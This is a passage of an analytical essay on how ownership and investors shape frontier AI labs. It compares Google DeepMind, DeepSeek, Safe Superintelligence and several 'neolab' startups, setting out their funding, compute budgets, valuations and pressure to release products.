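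It probably also explains why DeepMind became more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had made it harder for researchers to publish and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google had already seen OpenAI build a rival product, ChatGPT, on the transformer, which Google's researchers had published.

### Gemini and the end of the AlphaFold team

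DeepMind caught up in late 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. The model outperformed every rival, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again. Its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates, and Google's best released model scored below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on a general index of capability.

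One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding and agents. The engineer spoke anonymously and with hindsight, but Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas. If the account is right, Google's worry about its main business led the lab to focus on the less valuable product. A lab that depended on its own sales might have noticed sooner that programmers were the better customers.

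People who had worked on proteins were drawn into the effort to catch up. Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, an internal team trying to improve Google's coding models, and then left for Anthropic. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the year to July 2026, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time ones had left the company. For nine years DeepMind had organised its scientific work around single grand challenges. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads that work, said "the strategy has evolved", and DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields.

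Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* offers a less worrying explanation: AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and researchers elsewhere were already taking it further. Several of the researchers behind it moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic, so DeepMind has not given up on science. Breaking up a team that has finished its job is normal, but moving a Nobel laureate in chemistry to coding tools because competitors have better ones is much harder to explain without pressure on the research agenda.

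In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In a memo included in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he told staff that DeepMind had become "the AI engine room of Google". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. He oversees both frontier research and the Gemini app, which by then had more than 950 million monthly users. Three engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

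Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company that aims to automate research. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). However, Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in the new company and will supply its computing.

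As DeepMind's owner, Google also decides who may use its models. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. Anthropic had turned down a customer over the same issue. DeepMind's managers could not have done so without Google's consent, even though Google needed the money far less than Anthropic did.

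Still, a rich owner makes failure less dangerous. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis compares AI models, told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it. Google also has cloud computing, chips and products with billions of users. DeepMind lost some of its independence because the model was late, but nobody suggested that the lab might run out of money.

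### The comparison with Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the usual model for a research lab funded by another business, and ChinaTalk reports that Liang takes inspiration from it. The American telephone company AT&T set it up in 1925 and paid for it with income from its regulated monopoly. Its researchers produced the transistor, the Unix operating system and information theory, and their work won ten Nobel Prizes. In 1984 the US government broke up AT&T, and competition followed. The research staff shrank from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002, and by 2008 only four physicists still worked on basic research. Dubach concludes that great research needs protection from commercial pressure, based partly on the fact that only one person who worked at Bell Labs after the breakup has won a Nobel Prize. That count exaggerates the decline, since Nobel committees often reward work decades later.

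Like Bell Labs, DeepMind lost its freedom when its owner's business became less secure. But the breakup of AT&T took away the monopoly profits that had paid for Bell Labs, and the lab lost staff and money. Google's profits kept growing after ChatGPT, and DeepMind got more staff and money, along with different work. Even in its best years, though, DeepMind had less protection than Bell Labs. *The Next Bell Labs*, by Distressed Scientists, points out that AT&T had regulated returns and products that lasted for decades. No AI company has either. AT&T's customers also had almost no alternative before 1984, whereas someone who prefers ChatGPT to Google can switch in seconds.

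### A hedge fund's AI lab

Liang and two university classmates founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. In 2023 he created DeepSeek out of the fund's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. High-Flyer had already collected 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which no other Chinese company outside the technology giants had done. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that High-Flyer had over 50,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation.

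A hedge fund lives on fees. If it manages a sum *A* for its clients, charges them a yearly fee *m* and keeps a share *p* of their return *r*, it takes in

*A* × (*m* + *p* × *r*).

ChinaTalk gives High-Flyer's value as $8 billion, though that is probably the amount of money it managed. Suppose the fund charged 1 percent a year plus a fifth of any gains. A 20 percent return would then bring in $400 million before salaries and other costs, and a year without gains would bring in $80 million. Both sums are small next to the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but Liang could spend the money on research without having to promise anyone a product.

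Liang explained his reasons in two interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, the only interviews he had given by early 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In 2023 he said that venture funds were a poor match for a lab that put research first, because they eventually have to sell their shares and so want products quickly. In July 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. He also doubted that more investment leads to more innovation, because otherwise the biggest companies would already have made all the discoveries.

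At that point DeepSeek was the only one of China's seven leading AI startups without a consumer app. Liang thought the technology was still changing too fast for applications to be the priority, and he wanted other companies to build them on DeepSeek's models. He also thought Chinese companies had spent 30 years making money from other people's inventions, and he wanted to contribute new ones.

DeepSeek, however, sold access to its models as well as doing research. It let anyone download them, and charged developers to use copies running on its machines. Liang said the price left a small margin over costs. When DeepSeek V2 came out in May 2024, a million tokens cost about 1 yuan, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies soon cut their prices.

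In January 2025, DeepSeek released a free chatbot, and technology shares fell around the world. A lab without outside investors had built the kind of product that the fifth premise predicts, but Liang seems to have had little interest in it. According to leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it was putting so little effort into them, but kept them because the users were so loyal. A company desperate for revenue would be unlikely to neglect one of the world's most famous chatbots or consider closing it.

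### How DeepSeek managed with fewer chips

Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to learning less from the same data. DeepSeek could not buy enough chips to make up for this. Most other Chinese companies were copying the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang said that was sensible for anyone who wanted to launch a product quickly, but that a lab aiming at AGI had to work on the design itself.

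One result was multi-head latent attention. As a language model processes a text, it stores calculations about the earlier words to avoid repeating them. DeepSeek's method compresses these stored calculations to between 5 and 13 percent of their usual size, so the same memory can hold roughly 8 to 20 times as much text. A young researcher came up with the idea out of personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

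DeepSeek also developed its own version of mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. If a model has 100 such networks and uses ten at a time, that part of the model does about a tenth of the calculation that using all 100 would require.

Both methods reduce the number of chips needed for research and the cost of running a finished model. In February 2025 DeepSeek published figures for an average day, with theoretical revenue of $562,027 and a profit of 545 percent over cost. This implies that serving its users cost about $87,000 a day, less than a tenth of the reported daily cost of OpenAI's Sora. Actual revenue was lower because the calculation priced every token, including those that went to users of the free chatbot.

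According to the leaked minutes, required tasks are supposed to take up no more than half of a DeepSeek employee's time. Researchers choose how to spend the rest, if there is enough compute, and rarely work overtime. Liang was describing his company to people he wanted money from, so he had reason to make it sound attractive. But his account is very different from what Nolan heard at DeepMind, where one engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks because of the race to catch up.

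### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek had no outside investors for about three years, then raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* attributes the change to the rising cost of staying at the frontier while DeepSeek faced strong competition within China. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the fundraising.

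Liang contributed about $3 billion, which would pay for about six weeks of Anthropic's research compute at the rate estimated earlier for the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek gets more out of each chip, but a founder's fortune is still small compared with costs that triple every year.

The other investors accepted unusual terms. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, they had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

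Liang told investors at a four-hour meeting that AGI came before profit and that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He said nearly all of DeepSeek's resources would go into finding out how intelligent models could become, and that it had deliberately left many of its products unimproved. But he also said that business customers already supplied most of the revenue and that he expected them to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars that year. With enough growth, he said, DeepSeek could soon make a profit.

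By then DeepSeek was seeking a second round. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in late July the company told prospective investors it was suspending the deal, days after remarks attributed to Liang had spread online. ChinaTalk describes him as furious about the leak. A founder who urgently needed cash could not have suspended a deal for that reason. But Liang went back to the investors, and by October DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), nearly double what it had first sought.

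This second round counts against the idea that investors insist on early revenue. DeepSeek's sales were running at $1 billion a year in September, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, and the round implied a valuation of $86 billion, or 86 times annual sales. OpenAI's November valuation was about 31 times its annual sales. Investors were paying more for each dollar of DeepSeek's revenue, although its founder had told them that revenue was not his main concern. They may expect sales to grow quickly because DeepSeek is so cheap. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* cites a cost of 2 cents for a standard task on DeepSeek's V4 Flash, compared with $2.75 on Claude Fable 5.

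The money has nonetheless begun to change the company. DeepSeek hired a former venture capitalist as its finance chief in September and is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in early 2027. It planned to double its staff, including those working on AI agents. It is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Reuters has also reported that it is hiring engineers to design a chip for running finished models, a project that would make most sense if it expects many more users. Liang told investors that he had not decided whether to make chips and would rather buy them at a reasonable price.

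DeepSeek has begun investing in robotics. It owns 2 percent of the robot maker Unitree and has agreed to lead a funding round of tens of millions of dollars for the startup Winverse AI, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Liang had told investors that AI for the physical world could wait until models were able to improve themselves. The sums are too small to show that he has changed his mind, but a lab with plenty of cash can start such side projects more easily.

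### What each owner wants

Google needs AI models for its search engine, its cloud customers and an app with nearly a billion users. It would find it very hard to stop supporting DeepMind, and has no obvious reason to. It is more likely to keep paying but ask for different work, as it did after ChatGPT was released. A collapse in advertising profits could force Google to spend less on DeepMind. It could also spend less if another lab offered better models. Google rents chips to Anthropic and can own up to 15 percent of it, so it gains something even when Anthropic beats DeepMind. Google has weaker reasons to pay for research that its products will never use.

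High-Flyer had no such products to protect, and ChatGPT did not take away its clients, so its founder had no reason to declare a code red. DeepSeek gave its models to everyone, including rival funds, so an edge in trading can hardly have been the main aim. Liang seems to want to find out whether AGI is possible and to show that a Chinese lab can lead. This difference between the owners explains the pressure on their labs better than their wealth does, because Google was much richer than High-Flyer yet put much more pressure on its lab.

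DeepSeek was vulnerable because it depended on one person and one volatile source of income. A few bad years of trading could have cut off its money, and Liang could have lost interest. The new funding reduces both risks but brings in investors with other aims. Tencent wants AI for its platforms, and CATL may hope to supply data centres. The Chinese government wants cheap AI that runs on Chinese chips, and its fund is the only outside investor in the first round with voting rights. ChinaTalk reports that Liang already spends money on Huawei's chips partly to support the domestic industry, although investors had many doubts about training models on them.

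For now Liang can outvote all the other shareholders. The second funding round reduced his stake from 81.65 to 67.4 percent, just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires for the most important decisions. If DeepSeek listed and sold new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company, his stake would fall to about 61 percent, though he might still control the votes of the partnership he manages. The June 2026 investors cannot sell their shares until 2031, but people who buy on the Shanghai exchange will be able to sell the next day if they dislike his plans.

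## Safe Superintelligence and other startups funded without a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no parent company to fund it and no customers. Its money comes from venture funds and technology companies, the kinds of investor that OpenAI said it had to satisfy with a product. These investors have given SSI billions of dollars even though it has never had any revenue, so it is the strongest counterexample to the fourth premise, that a lab needs revenue before long to keep raising money.

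### One goal and one product

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy shortly after he left OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the launch on 19 June 2024. SSI announced on a one-page website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people that does not endanger them. The company said it would have no product cycles to distract it and that its business model protected its work from "short-term commercial pressures".

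SSI's pledge rules out selling anything before it builds a superintelligence, but investors can still expect enormous profits from the superintelligence itself. SSI also planned to improve its AI "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so if it believed rivals were about to build superintelligence first, it could feel as much pressure to hurry as any other lab.

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described one way that a launch can distort research. He suspects that when researchers choose the tasks a model is rewarded for in post-training, they take ideas from well-known public tests because they want the model to score well at launch. This was one of his two guesses about why models pass hard tests and then make the same simple mistake twice. He compared such a model to a student who practises 10,000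 hours for programming contests and wins them, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people, and SSI is working on it. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about how to build a machine that learns like this, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Since SSI has published no research, outsiders cannot check whether having no customers has led it to better or safer ideas.

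### How much money SSI has raised

Reports of how much Safe Superintelligence has raised range from about $2 billion to $8 billion. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found one page that put the total at $14.1 billion. FutureSearch's own figure of $8 billion is the sum of three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Evidence for the amount |
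|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | SSI announced it |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Sutskever later gave $3 billion as the total so far |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion | Not disclosed | Press reports only |

Safe Superintelligence's first $3 billion in funding is well established. The rest came from Nvidia, and neither company has said how much it was. Bloomberg put it at "multiple billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

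SiliconANGLE itself gives a total of more than $7 billion, and the Israeli newspaper Globes gives $7 billion. These totals may leave out the first round, since the second and third alone add up to about $7 billion. The best estimate is therefore about $8 billion, but it could be off by a billion or two if the reports about Nvidia are wrong.

Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, while the startup was raising funds at the $32 billion valuation. A sale could have ended SSI's need for money, but Sutskever refused. He said that Gross, then chief executive, "in some sense said yes" and was the only person at SSI to leave for Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and told staff and investors, in a message reproduced in SSI's *Updates* (2025), "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

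Nobody has published Meta's price. If it was close to $32 billion, investors who had bought in at $5 billion could have made about six times their money in nine months. One would expect venture investors to insist on a return at such a time, but SSI was not sold. Either the investors preferred to wait or they could not make Sutskever sell.

### The deal with Nvidia

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia said that its investment, together with access to its new Vera Rubin computers, would let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). In a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said it expected to have ten times as much compute within 12 months and wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

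Nvidia got several things in return besides shares:

- It looked at SSI's secret research before investing, which hardly any outsider has done.
- The two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computers, so Nvidia can learn what an unusual kind of AI might need from its chips.
- It took a customer from a competitor. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

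Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) adds that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia can get these benefits even if SSI never finds a customer. Google's parent, Alphabet, has also invested in SSI, so two rival chip suppliers have had reasons to support a lab that sells nothing. Venture funds covered SSI's first two years, but the expensive part of its work was funded by a strategic investor.

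The deal also makes SSI look more like other frontier labs. In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the industry was returning to an "age of research", and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to spend money, unlike telling researchers to find something new. Eight months later SSI was buying a very large computer. The purchase is consistent with his view if SSI is scaling up a new method instead of the usual one, but it supports Patel's objection that a lab has to confirm its ideas at larger and larger scales.

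### How large is the gap in research compute?

Patel put that objection to Sutskever, asking how SSI would find the one good idea among 50 without the compute of OpenAI or Google. Sutskever answered that rivals spend much of what they raise on serving users and building products. SSI had raised only $3 billion, but he said "simple math" showed that the gap in research compute was a lot smaller once that spending was subtracted.

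Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever did not dispute the figure. He said it mattered what a lab did with the money, and that the big labs had to divide theirs among many kinds of work.

Neither of them did the sum, but it is possible to attempt one. Let *C* be what a rival spends on compute in a year, *r* the share that goes to research, *q* the share of that research that only improves products, and *n* the number of separate lines of work that divide what is left. The compute behind any one line is then

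*C* × *r* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *n*.

For OpenAI in 2025, *C* was about $17.2 billion, going by its payments to Microsoft, and *r* was about 62 percent. There are no figures for *q* and *n*, so suppose that half of the research was product work and the rest was split equally among four lines.

Any estimate of SSI's budget is also a guess. If SSI planned to make its $3 billion last three years, and each of its roughly 50 employees cost $2 million a year, it would have $0.9 billion a year left for compute.

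| What to count for OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of SSI's $0.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All payments to Microsoft | 17.2 | 19 |
| Payments booked as research | 10.6 | 12 |
| Half of those, without product work | 5.3 | 6 |
| One of four equal lines of work | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Sutskever is right that the headline figures exaggerate the gap between OpenAI and SSI. Leaving out serving and product work reduces OpenAI's advantage from 19-fold to sixfold, which is still large. OpenAI's research compute looks comparable to SSI's only after the last and most doubtful step.

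Dividing by four assumes that three quarters of OpenAI's remaining research is useless for what SSI is studying, but a better training method found in one project often helps the others. OpenAI can also move machines to promising work, as it did when it took them away from Sora, while SSI has no other projects to take machines from. But if SSI is pursuing an idea that nobody at OpenAI believes in, OpenAI spends no compute on that idea and SSI is ahead. Sutskever's argument is therefore much stronger for a lab with an original idea than for one trying to do the same thing as its rivals with less money. He granted something similar when he said that compute matters most when everyone works within the same paradigm.

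SSI could also have spent faster. If it had spent the $3 billion in one year, it would have had $2.9 billion for compute, and OpenAI's research payments would have been less than four times that amount. But SSI would then have needed new investors within a year, so the gap in compute exists partly because SSI spends slowly enough to be able to stay silent for longer.

The Nvidia deal should narrow the gap. If SSI multiplies its compute by ten in a year when the leading labs triple theirs, the ratio of their compute to SSI's falls to three tenths of what it was. The deal also makes SSI much more expensive to run. Suppose SSI had spent $2 billion by the summer of 2026 and had $6 billion left. If the price of computing power hasn't changed, ten times as much would cost $9 billion a year, and the money would last about eight months at full use. If the new machines do three times as much work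 per dollar, it would last almost two years.

FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) describes $8 billion as an enormous financial runway. That was fair before SSI decided to scale up. $6 billion could fund a lab with 50 employees and a modest computer for years, but not one trying to keep up with the frontier.

### Would SSI release something early?

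Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market, but he gave two reasons the plan might change.

The first was practical. Building a superintelligence might take a long time. He did not explain why this would matter, but money is an obvious reason. He guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to 20 years away. On the assumptions above, SSI has enough money to run its new machines at full use for at most two years, so even on his shortest estimate it would have to raise money at least once more. By then, investors might be hard to persuade if SSI had nothing to show them.

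The second reason was that people need to see powerful AI. Sutskever said that reading an essay about what AI will do is "incomparable" to watching an AI do it. He thinks that even most people who work in AI cannot really imagine the systems they are trying to build. Once AI feels powerful to them, he predicts, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, competitors will start to work together on safety, and governments and the public will want to act. Over the previous year, he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and he said this might affect SSI's plans.

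Patel had a different argument for early release. He said that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mainly because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AI should be an exception. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even if SSI aimed directly for one, and that the only question was what to release first.

Ilya Sutskever's idea of a superintelligence makes some kind of release almost unavoidable. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows rather little and learns programming or medicine by doing it, rather than a finished mind that already knows every job. Such a system has to work for someone before it is useful, so the last stage of SSI's research would look a lot like serving customers.

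An early release by SSI would not prove that its investors had forced it, because Sutskever gave a reason for an early release that was unrelated to money months before anyone reported that investors were growing impatient. The form of the release would be better evidence. A monthly subscription would suggest that SSI needed the money, since a lab that only wanted to show the public what AI could do might give a demonstration or publish a report instead.

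Sutskever told Patel that SSI would concentrate on research for now and that the answer to how it would earn a return "will reveal itself". He also expects that when one company succeeds, others will work out how to build something similar and competition will push prices down, although each might keep an advantage in the field where its AI has learned the most. Such competition would make it harder for the investors who valued SSI at $32 billion to earn their return. On the assumptions used earlier for a lab with that valuation and no revenue, SSI has to become worth about $1.4 trillion if it succeeds.

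### The model that did not appear in August

In August 2026 SSI seemed close to releasing its first model. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to do so before September. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not say whose it was. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected the clues that led people to think it was SSI's, including a remark by the commentator Andrew Curran that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Curran called this an unverified rumour.

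Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its training ends. Normally, a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. The model can use a document supplied during a conversation but does not retain it afterward. According to Globes, experts thought that SSI had found a way to update the weights while the model reads. The newspaper also quoted a researcher in Toronto who had tried a model from an unnamed, secretive company and was amazed at how much information it had about him. None of the experts had confirmed that the model was SSI's.

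The report that investors were pressing for a product comes from the same article and is weakly sourced. Globes wrote that "it is estimated" that some investors were pushing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch, but it did not say who had made the estimate. The investors it listed included Nvidia, which had put money into SSI only a month earlier, knowing that there was no product. The claim is plausible, because investors in a silent company naturally want news, but no letter, board vote or on-the-record statement from an investor supports it.

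FutureSearch found that by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, and had posted no announcement on its website since the Nvidia deal. In August, FutureSearch had estimated a 38 percent chance that SSI would show the public something before the end of 2026. In November it lowered that estimate to 5 percent.

Baker may have been mistaken, or SSI may have changed its plans. It may also have shown a model privately to a few people. That would fit what Casado wrote, but he could just as well have been describing another company's work. Both men's firms own shares in SSI and gain if others think more highly of it, so their remarks are weak evidence about its research. If investors were pushing for a product, Sutskever had resisted them for at least another 11 weeks.

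In the 29 months from its founding to mid-November, SSI said little publicly and released no product. OpenAI went even longer without a product, more than four years after 2015, although it published a great deal in that time. Unlike OpenAI in those years, SSI has been funded by investors rather than donors, and with much more money.

### Five other startups

SSI might still be a special case, since very few people have Sutskever's reputation, but other well-known researchers have also raised large sums before they had any revenue. Investors call their companies "neolabs". *The Rise of NeoLabs* (Kotite and Rosenberg, 2026) counts more than 40 that have together raised over $40 billion since 2024. Kotite and Rosenberg are partners at Radical Ventures, which backs one of these companies, so they have a reason to make the trend sound impressive.

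FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) compares SSI with five of the others.

| Startup, founder and starting date | Money raised | Plan | First release | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati, February 2025) | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Models that customers can adapt | Tinker, October 2025 | Sales of over $100 million a year |
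| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin, March 2024) | About $4.6 billion | Open-weight models | Beam 1.0, its first open-weight model, October 2026 | About 230 staff |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver, late 2025) | $1.1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience | None | Computers on order from Google |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun, late 2025) | $1.03 billion | AI that models how the world works | None listed by FutureSearch | No dedicated computing contract |
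| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean, August 2026) | Reportedly hundreds of millions | Automated research | None | Alphabet supplies its first year of computing |

Thinking Machines was the first of these startups to sell a product. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Three months later the company launched Tinker, a service that lets developers adapt existing models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a large open-weight model, which entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings in thirteenth place. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* notes that other companies run Inkling for most of its users, so Thinking Machines receives only a small part of what those users pay.

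These sales cannot be paying for the company's research. Nvidia, which has also invested in Thinking Machines, announced that the lab would install at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin machines, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. FutureSearch estimates that this much computing costs around $50 billion, and a year of sales at the reported rate would cover 0.2 percent of that. Tinker is useful to the company mainly as a way to show investors that there is demand for its products.

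Nvidia thus made much the same bargain with a lab that sells products and a lab that refuses to, so it cannot have regarded a product as essential. FutureSearch even thinks that Thinking Machines' commitment to making money lowers its chances of reaching the frontier. That may be true, but FutureSearch's forecasts provide little evidence for it. It expects SSI to have a frontier model by April 2031 and Thinking Machines by January 2032, a gap of only nine months, and the range for each covers more than a decade.

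Reflection AI took longer, releasing Beam 1.0, its first open-weight model, 31 months after the company started. Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index, when the fifth-best model scored 54. FutureSearch could firmly confirm only $2.13 billion of the $4.6 billion Reflection is said to have raised. Reflection rents computers from SpaceX, the owner of its rival xAI, for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The rent alone would use up $4.6 billion in 31 months and $2.13 billion in 14, so Reflection will soon have to raise more money or earn some.

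Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are closer to SSI. Silver, of Ineffable, led research at DeepMind on systems that learn by trial and error, and he thinks AI should learn from its own experience instead of from human writing. FutureSearch found that Ineffable had released no models, papers or products. The company has a contract with Google Cloud for one of the largest clusters of its kind. LeCun, of AMI Labs, pioneered methods behind today's AI and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He says that nobody will reach human-level AI with language models. According to FutureSearch (2026), AMI Labs had not signed a dedicated contract for computing by mid-October 2026. It may not need one yet, if its approach does depend less on scale.

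Dean's Discovery Loop is too new to say much about, and it may not become a frontier lab. FutureSearch expects it to run experiments with other companies' models, at least at first.

SSI is therefore not the only startup to have raised a billion dollars without a product, but no other startup in the table has raised as much as SSI while refusing to release anything. The two with the next largest sums have both released models, and one has been selling products since its first year. None of the products in the table is a chatbot or a video app for the public, so these companies are further evidence against the fifth premise.

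These companies have also publicly demonstrated less than the labs in earlier sections. By November 2026 neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection had a model near the top of the rankings, and nobody outside SSI knows how good its work is. So far these startups have shown that investors will fund an attempt to match the best models, but it is still unknown whether a lab without a product can reach the frontier and stay there.

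### What the investors are paying for

Kotite and Rosenberg say that investors funded SSI because of its people and their goal rather than anything it had demonstrated. The same is true of most of the other startups. The government of Albania, Murati's home country, invested $10 million in Thinking Machines and is unlikely to have based that decision on the company's sales.

Investors who back a startup for its people can lose interest when those people leave. In November 2025 Thinking Machines was discussing a new round at a valuation of $50 billion. Three of its co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and the talks reportedly collapsed. In August its shares were trading at prices that implied a value of about $13.5 billion, only a little more than investors had paid a year earlier, although the company by then had a product and a model. SSI lost its chief executive in 2025 and still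 attracted billions from Nvidia a year later, probably because investors cared most about Sutskever. If he left, SSI would have no revenue or published research to fall back on.

These sums are large for startups but small for frontier research. If 40 companies have raised $40 billion, the average is $1 billion each, which would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's research compute at the rate estimated for the third quarter of 2026. FutureSearch therefore questions why investors fund them. OpenAI and Anthropic are already using AI to speed up their own research, and if that continues, FutureSearch argues, the two labs will build superintelligence long before any startup catches up. On this argument, anyone who invests in a neolab must expect language models to stop improving, and every prediction that they would has been wrong so far.

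Investors can make money from a neolab in other ways, though. Meta tried to buy SSI when it was a year old, so an investor might hope for a sale to a larger company even if the research never makes money. Nvidia earns something from selling the chips. A venture fund can also lose money on most of its companies and still do well if one reaches the value given by the required-value formula. FutureSearch is right that a startup has little chance of beating the large labs by taking the same approach with a fraction of the compute, but Silver, LeCun and Sutskever are each betting on an approach that differs from the large labs'.

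Venture funds, with their ten-year terms, can rarely wait as long as some of these startups may need. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs both raised their money in the spring of 2026, and FutureSearch's middle estimates for when they will have a frontier model are October 2036 and June 2039 respectively. Those dates could be too pessimistic, because FutureSearch defines success partly by public rankings, which may be slow to reflect the abilities of an unusual kind of AI. If the dates are roughly right, the funds will have to sell their shares before the research is finished, and they are relying on later investors to be at least as hopeful as they are.

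That hope depends on the market, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's dropped below their listing price within weeks, and OpenAI raised only half of what it had sought. A fall like this affects startups later, because a private company gets no new official price until it sells more shares. The price a fund can pay is proportional to what it expects the company to be worth if it succeeds. If investors came to think that success would be worth a quarter less, a fund that had been willing to value a lab at $32 billion would now value it at $24 billion. A company with growing sales can at least use its accounts to argue for a higher valuation.

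Nvidia's role adds to the risk. It has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Ineffable, so four of the six startups that FutureSearch compares depend partly on one company's willingness to finance its own customers. If demand for chips fell, Nvidia might have less money for such deals just as venture funds became more cautious.

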